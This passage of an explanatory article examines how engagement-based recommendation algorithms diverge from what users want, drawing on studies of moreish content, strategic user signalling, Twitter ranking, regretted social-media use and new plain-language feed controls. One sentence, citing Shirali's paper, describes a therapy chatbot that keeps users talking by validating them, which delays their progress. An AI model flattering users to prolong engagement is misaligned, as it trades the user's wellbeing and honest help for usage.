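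Maximising engagement works well when none of the content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it has about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, but a platform doesn't know whether its content is more like salad or chips.

### What else could a platform measure?

The simplest remedy is to ask people after a session whether it was worth their time. In the feed with p = 0 and q = 8/9, every item is worth a net 1, so a session of 19 items is worth 19. In the feed with p = q = 0.8, a session of 19 items contains on average ten that the person wanted and nine that they did not, so it is worth 10 × 2 − 19 = 1, the same as the average session of three items. Both feeds have the same average session length, but satisfaction rises with length in the first and stays flat in the second. If p is greater than q, longer sessions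 are worth less beyond a certain length.

Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to learn what kind of content a platform has, and therefore how far to trust engagement. A platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. If they wanted five items and consumed nine, then p/(1 − p) = 4 and p is 0.8. But the platform should not simply minimise regretted time, since people who never visit regret none, and the best feed in the earlier example included one unwanted item per visit.

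The number of visitors is informative too, because people with better things to do leave first. Suppose W is spread evenly across the population from 0.5 to 2. At p = 0, everyone visits and consumes five items. At p = 0.8, only people with W below 1.11 visit, about 41% of the population, and they consume nine items each. Average session length nearly doubles, but total consumption falls by about a quarter. A company that looked only at the people still using its app would see the longer sessions and miss the fall in visitors and total consumption.

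Design changes can also serve as tests. A reminder to take a break gives system 2 a chance to decide. People who are still interested will carry on, so if many leave straight after a break, system 1 was probably keeping them on the feed. Autoplay removes that chance to decide, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

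Even offering more choice can backfire. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, a page of five has a 67% chance of including at least one that does, though it also gives system 2 better options.

All these inferences depend on assumptions about how the design affects people. Kleinberg and colleagues also count the items consumed in the second phase as errors, because they judge consumption from a long-run perspective.

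### Can users train the algorithm themselves?

People who know that an algorithm learns from their behaviour can skip things they would enjoy to get better recommendations later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead they have to look for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Their deliberate system 2 decides whether to start listening to a recommendation, and their impulsive system 1 determines how long they listen.

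Suppose calm music is worth 10 to the listener each time and the singer is worth 8, but the listener plays four calm songs in a row and ten of the singer's. An algorithm that maximises listening has a reason to prefer calm music only if the listener accepts the singer less than 40% of the time, because 40% of ten songs is four.

If enough other users are happy with the singer, the algorithm will recommend the singer first. The listener can refuse, and since nobody who wanted the singer would do that, one refusal is enough to identify them. Accepting every time gives 8 per recommendation. Refusing gives 0 once and 10 every time after that. If the listener multiplies the value of each later recommendation by a further factor of γ, refusing is better when γ is greater than 8/10. Shirali expresses this as a minimum horizon, where r(calm) and r(singer) are the two rewards:

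1/(1 − γ) > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

Here the listener has to look at least five recommendations ahead, or ten if the singer were worth 9. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and so behaves exactly like someone who wants nothing else. They lose 2 units on every recommendation for as long as they use the service, while a more patient listener takes a loss only once.

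Shirali then adds a button that the listener can click to show disinterest. Clicking takes a little effort, say 0.2 units, and gives no direct reward. But the algorithm can now identify the listener from the click, so they can accept the singer just under 40% of the time instead of giving up all the singer's songs. The first step is then worth about 0.4 × 8 − 0.2 = 3 instead of 0, and the minimum horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

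The button helps because it lets people send a signal without changing what they consume, so a button that took a lot of effort to use would be no better than refusing. The effort itself does not help, since an effortless click would lower the horizon slightly further, to 3.4.

This analysis treats the decision to start listening as the meaningful signal and the length of listening as the unreliable one. It also assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has a perfect model of their strategy. Shirali cites evidence that users behave strategically, but plenty of people probably don't know what an algorithm infers when they skip a song. Steering an algorithm may be harder on users when the stakes are higher. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot keeps conversations going by validating what the user says, which delays real progress. To steer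 it, the user would have to turn down comfort when they most wanted it.

### What Twitter's ranking chose

Milli and colleagues tested whether a real engagement-based ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This second set controls for the user's choice of whom to follow. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

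The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
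| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly better than the most recent tweets. The conflict was mainly over political tweets, where the algorithm chose angrier ones that people wanted less. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform, so a company that measured only time would have seen it as a success.

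The researchers also built a third timeline from stated preferences. They scored each person's answers about roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then took the ten tweets with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection.

But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, apparently because people object to political abuse mostly when it targets their own side. The stated-preference timeline and the algorithm's also did not differ significantly in their effect on people's views of either side.

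This result complicates the idea that engagement reveals our biases and statements reveal our considered values. Milli and colleagues contrast it with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by engagement favoured content from people's own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced that bias. They suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, ranking by stated preference would also favour content from people's own political side.

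The researchers tried another version that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards an out-group. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It worked because many tweets had equal scores. But the tie-break reflected the researchers' own judgement about what is good for public debate, which a user who enjoyed the hostility might not share.

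The stated-preference results come from an exploratory analysis, and the pool of 20 tweets was small. Engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. A real platform has far more content, but it would have to predict people's answers instead of asking about every post. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time. Milli and colleagues mention experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about the other side.

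### How much use do people regret?

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how much more time people spend on social media than they would have chosen in advance. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

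Some participants, chosen at random, could use the app to set a daily limit for each of these. Changes took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end of the study. Over 12 weeks, the group offered limits used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Like Ben, who gives his cigarettes away each morning, they wanted to restrict their later choices. Most commitment devices are far less popular than this one.

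In a separate random assignment, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The lasting effect suggests that use is partly a habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves out. Habit makes temptation more harmful, because giving in today increases the desire to use the apps tomorrow.

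Allcott and colleagues combined the two experiments in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 22 minutes is a direct measurement, but the 48 depends on assumptions such as how habits fade. The participants had volunteered, and the surveys walked them through setting limits to match the use they had described as ideal, so simply adding the feature to a phone would probably have had a smaller effect. However, the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to look more like the American population.

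Individuals also differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A platform that cut everyone's feed by a third would annoy many users who were getting what they wanted.

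People can also overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the benefit to users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion for a single platform. Most users therefore seem closer to the person with p = 0.8, who wastes time but still gains from visiting, than to the person with p = 5/6. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 4%.

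The evidence that people feel better when they cut down is modest. People who were paid to cut down reported being less distracted, and their overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised well-being by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Neither group reported a clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The case for calling the extra time a mistake therefore relies mostly on what people chose for themselves in advance.

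Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test for individual features. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds increase use, so data on time spent cannot separate them, and Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the difference. The difference has started to matter in court, where a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

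### Telling a feed what to show

Platforms have collected some stated preferences for years. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) describes combining predictions based on behaviour with predictions based on user surveys. In 2026, several platforms began letting people type what they wanted to see.

On Threads, a user can write a public post such as "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts" to adjust their feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Instagram shows people a list of topics its system has inferred they like, and lets them add or remove topics. Instagram says its recommendation system had represented interests only as numbers, and language models can now describe them in words that people can read and correct.

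YouTube is testing a separate feed that follows a written prompt, such as a request for guided meditations under ten minutes to unwind after work. In October, Facebook added a chatbot prompt for its main feed and short videos. Hutchinson reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) that Facebook may also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post as interesting or not.

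These controls resemble the button in Shirali's model, since people can state a preference without skipping anything. They may work better, because a sentence can convey much more than a click. But a request that expires after three days has to be repeated, which puts some of the burden back on the user.

The controls also leave out some things that people want. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, notes that users could not ask Instagram for more posts from the accounts they follow. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, found that further controls in testing still did not meet some of users' biggest requests. Choosing topics also does little about moreishness, because someone who asks for science videos could get the ones that are hardest to stop watching.

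No one seems to have independently tested yet how much these requests change what people see. Facebook promises that recommendations will "update in real time", but that is the company's own description. Researchers could check by collecting people's feeds before and after a request, much as Milli and colleagues collected timelines. It would be more revealing to test what happens when someone asks for less celebrity gossip and then lingers on every gossip post that still appears. The platforms' descriptions of these tools do not explain which of these conflicting signals would take priority.

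Platforms still rely heavily on behaviour. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that the code X released in January 2026 uses predictions of engagement to distribute posts. It also reports that better recommendations increased time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. As the feeds with nine-item sessions show, such increases could mean that people were enjoying themselves more or finding it harder to leave. On YouTube, videos people watch in the custom feed go into their ordinary viewing history and may influence their main recommendations.

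The companies may also judge the new controls by engagement. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes the controls as a way for platforms to boost engagement, and YouTube is monitoring how its custom feed affects views, watch time and revenue. Someone who asks for a ten-minute meditation and then closes the app has got what they wanted, but by those measures the visit may look worse than an evening of autoplay.
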